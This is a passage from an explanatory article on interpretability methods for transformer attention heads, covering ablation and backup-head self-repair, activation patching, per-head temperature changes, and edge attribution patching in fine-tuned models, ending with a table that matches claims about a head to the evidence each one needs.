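After an ablation, other heads can compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines this with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Heads called name movers copy the name to the end of the sentence. When *Copy Suppression* ablated three of them, two changes in later heads hid part of the damage. Backup heads attended more to the name and copied it, and negative heads, which normally attend to the name and lower its score, attended to it less.

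Researchers can detect this by comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. If a head adds 2 to the score of "blue" but removing it lowers the final score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers. A head may therefore normally retrieve the answer even if removing it has little effect. To check, researchers can remove the likely backups too, or hold later heads at their original outputs.

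Ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance. Setting the head's output to zero creates a state that the model never encountered in training, and this unfamiliar state may cause the damage. A head that adds the same vector to the residual stream in every text would look important if researchers set its output to zero, but not if they replaced the output with its average. An effect that appears with both methods is more likely to come from information about the particular text.

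### Patching between matched prompts

Activation patching tests which information the head carries. In the jam example, the researcher runs the prompt with the colours swapped and copies the head's output at the last position into the run with the original prompt. If the head carries the answer, "red" should gain on "blue", which wouldn't be expected from general damage to the model. Suppose the score for "blue" minus the score for "red" is 4 in the original prompt and −4 in the swapped one. If patching lowers the difference from 4 to 1, it has produced 3/8 of the full switch from 4 to −4.

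The patched output is one the model really produces, but it may not suit its new context. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, patching one late-layer head moved the prediction in the wrong direction, by 25.5% of the difference between the two runs. A patching result is most informative if the researcher predicted the new answer before patching.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two kinds of intervention. The researchers first identified heads whose outputs changed the model's answers in a predictable way, then ablated more and more of them. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they ablated the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads to get a similar effect.

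The claim about the jam prompt also includes the head's recurrence across refits, so the researcher should patch the matching head in every refit. If patching changes the answer in only some refits, the attention pattern recurs but its function does not. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether findings survive new seeds, small changes in settings and paraphrased inputs.

### Changing one head's temperature

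Dividing a head's attention scores by a temperature $\tau$ changes how concentrated its attention is but leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves that

$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\tau^3}$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is the variance of the scores, weighted by attention. A higher temperature therefore always raises entropy unless all the scores are equal. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 raises the entropy from 0.64 to 0.97 nats, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 0.16.

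Zhai and colleagues changed the temperature of a whole model during training. To test a claim about one head, the researcher changes only that head's temperature in the finished model and holds the other heads' attention weights fixed, since they might otherwise adapt. If the model's answer stays the same over a wide range of temperatures, the head's low entropy is not important for that answer. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses the high-temperature extreme of this test, giving selected heads uniform attention and leaving the others unmodified.

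If the answer does change, the cause could be either more diffuse attention or less weight on "blue", since a higher temperature produces both. To separate these, the researcher can keep the entropy the same and move the weight to other tokens.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, made this comparison in models that answer questions about images. Before answering, the models generate "latent" tokens, during which they attend to the image more narrowly. Guo and colleagues took questions that three such models answered correctly only with these tokens, removed the tokens, and changed how attention was distributed over the image during the answer. Using the narrow pattern from the latent tokens recovered 47%, 39% and 36% of the correct answers. Equally concentrated attention on random parts of the image recovered 42%, 33% and 33%.

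The small differences were not statistically significant, so the benefit may have come mainly from concentration. But the comparison used only questions that the models got wrong without the latent tokens, and almost any change that alters the models' answers would correct some of those. Attention to the right parts of the image recovered 49–60%, so location probably matters too.

### Changes in attention and causal importance

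Large changes inside a model can also be mistaken for important ones. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models (trained them further on a particular task) with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, using six datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

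To measure the change in attention, they ran each model on the same texts before and after fine-tuning. For each row of attention weights, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_j a_j \ln (a_j/a'_j)$, where $a_j$ is the old weight on token $j$ and $a'_j$ the new one. They averaged the results over rows, texts and the heads in each layer. Unlike a change in entropy, the divergence captures attention that moves from one token to another. If a row changes from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), its entropy stays the same but the divergence is 1.46 nats.

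They estimated causal importance with edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. Patching every edge separately would be slow, so EAP approximates the effects using gradients:

$$S = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,g \cdot (a - a')\,]\,\bigr|$$

Here $a$ is the activation for the original text and $a'$ is the activation for a corrupted version, such as a film review with the word "tedious" masked. The gradient $g$ measures how much a small change in the later component's input changes the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer. If the activation changes by (0.5, 1) and the gradient is (2, 1), the estimated effect is 2. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts.

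The approximation is accurate only for small changes. It may underestimate the influences on where a low-entropy head attends, because the softmax hardly responds to small changes when one token has nearly all the weight. Li, Sen and colleagues therefore checked the 400 highest-scoring edges with real activation patching. Corrupting these edges reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random edges.

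The layers whose attention changed most were often not the layers with the highest EAP scores. The paper calls the magnitude of change "only weakly correlated" with causal relevance but doesn't give a coefficient for this comparison. Activation consistency was no better at identifying causally relevant layers. CKA between the original and fine-tuned models changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where changes from all earlier layers have accumulated. *When Shallow Wins* found a similar mismatch between the layers with the largest changes in activation length and those most sensitive to noise.

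To measure how concentrated EAP scores and attention change were across layers, Li, Sen and colleagues divided each layer's value by the total for all layers and calculated the normalised entropy of these shares. EAP scores had an entropy of 0.40 to 0.74, and attention change was more evenly spread in every case. In a 16-layer model, 0.40 is equivalent to an even spread over about 3 layers, and 0.74 to one over about 8. This entropy is calculated over layers, not tokens, so it doesn't measure how focused any attention head is.

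The comparison is not entirely fair because the EAP totals include feedforward networks, while the attention measure covers only heads. The totals also count only the top 400 edges, which makes importance look more concentrated. And a component that already performed its function before fine-tuning can be important without changing.

The 400 edges are also not very selective among heads. For question answering on the CoQA dataset, they involved 109 of GPT-2's 144 heads. Li, Sen and colleagues compare these with 24 induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and report a 16.7% overlap (the share of heads in either group that are in both). This means 19 of the 24 induction heads were among the 109, but a random selection of 109 heads would include about 18.

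A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that some of the selected components matter. When the researchers froze the components shared by two tasks and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one task, the model performed 2–84% better on the other than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

### The case for cheap metrics

Interventions quickly add up to a lot of computation. In a model with 4,096 heads, a single run gives the entropy of every head, but testing every pair of heads for backups would take 8.4 million runs per text. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation of an interpretability method may take too many resources for large studies.

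The compute required is a weaker reason to skip further tests on small models. Huang's whole analysis of GPT-2 took under four minutes on one Apple processor. Some controls also take little compute in large models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several kinds of randomised comparison need at most one extra run, and that 20 such comparisons can be enough for a significance test at the 5% level.

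Metrics that take little compute are also useful for monitoring training. In a one-layer model with eight heads, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the entropy of two heads fell just as the model learned one part of its task. This suggested that the model had to find the right attention pattern before it could improve. To test this, the researchers pushed attention towards the correct pattern. A model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps then learned the task in under 1,000.

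Other researchers use entropy only to suggest hypotheses or accompany interventions. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses it to suggest where model families diverge, and *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) treats it as a "descriptive companion" to interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its stricter standards because such work aims to generate hypotheses, not test them.

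Screening heads by entropy is reasonable if researchers know what the screen misses. A screen that keeps only low-entropy heads will include some that do nothing and exclude important heads that attend broadly. Ablating a random sample of the rejected heads would show how often the screen misses important ones.

### Claims and the evidence they need

Huang ranks evidence on five ascending levels: correlation, decodability, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. Huang places the five GPT-2 heads on the third level, an intervention effect. The table applies similar distinctions to the jam example.

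| Claim | Least evidence needed | Can entropy or consistency supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The head is focused on these texts | Entropy of its attention rows, with text lengths | Yes, entropy |
| The head attends to the answer | Attention weights on prompts that vary the answer's wording and position | No |
| Training made the head focused | The same measurement in untrained models and early checkpoints | Yes, entropy |
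| The head recurs across refits | Similarity above that of unrelated heads and untrained refits | Yes, consistency of attention patterns |
| The head's entropy predicts correct answers | AUROC on new questions, controlling for length and difficulty | Yes, entropy with correctness labels |
| The model needs the head | More harm from ablating it than from ablating matched heads, on new prompts | No |
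| The head carries the answer | Patching between matched prompts changes the answer as predicted | No |
| The head's focus affects the answer | A temperature change, compared with equally focused attention elsewhere | No, entropy only checks that the intervention worked |
| The head retrieves the answer | The evidence for attending to, needing and carrying the answer, plus an account of how the head finds it that predicts new cases | No |
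| The same retrieval mechanism recurs across refits | All of the evidence for retrieval, repeated in each refit | No, consistency only finds candidate heads |
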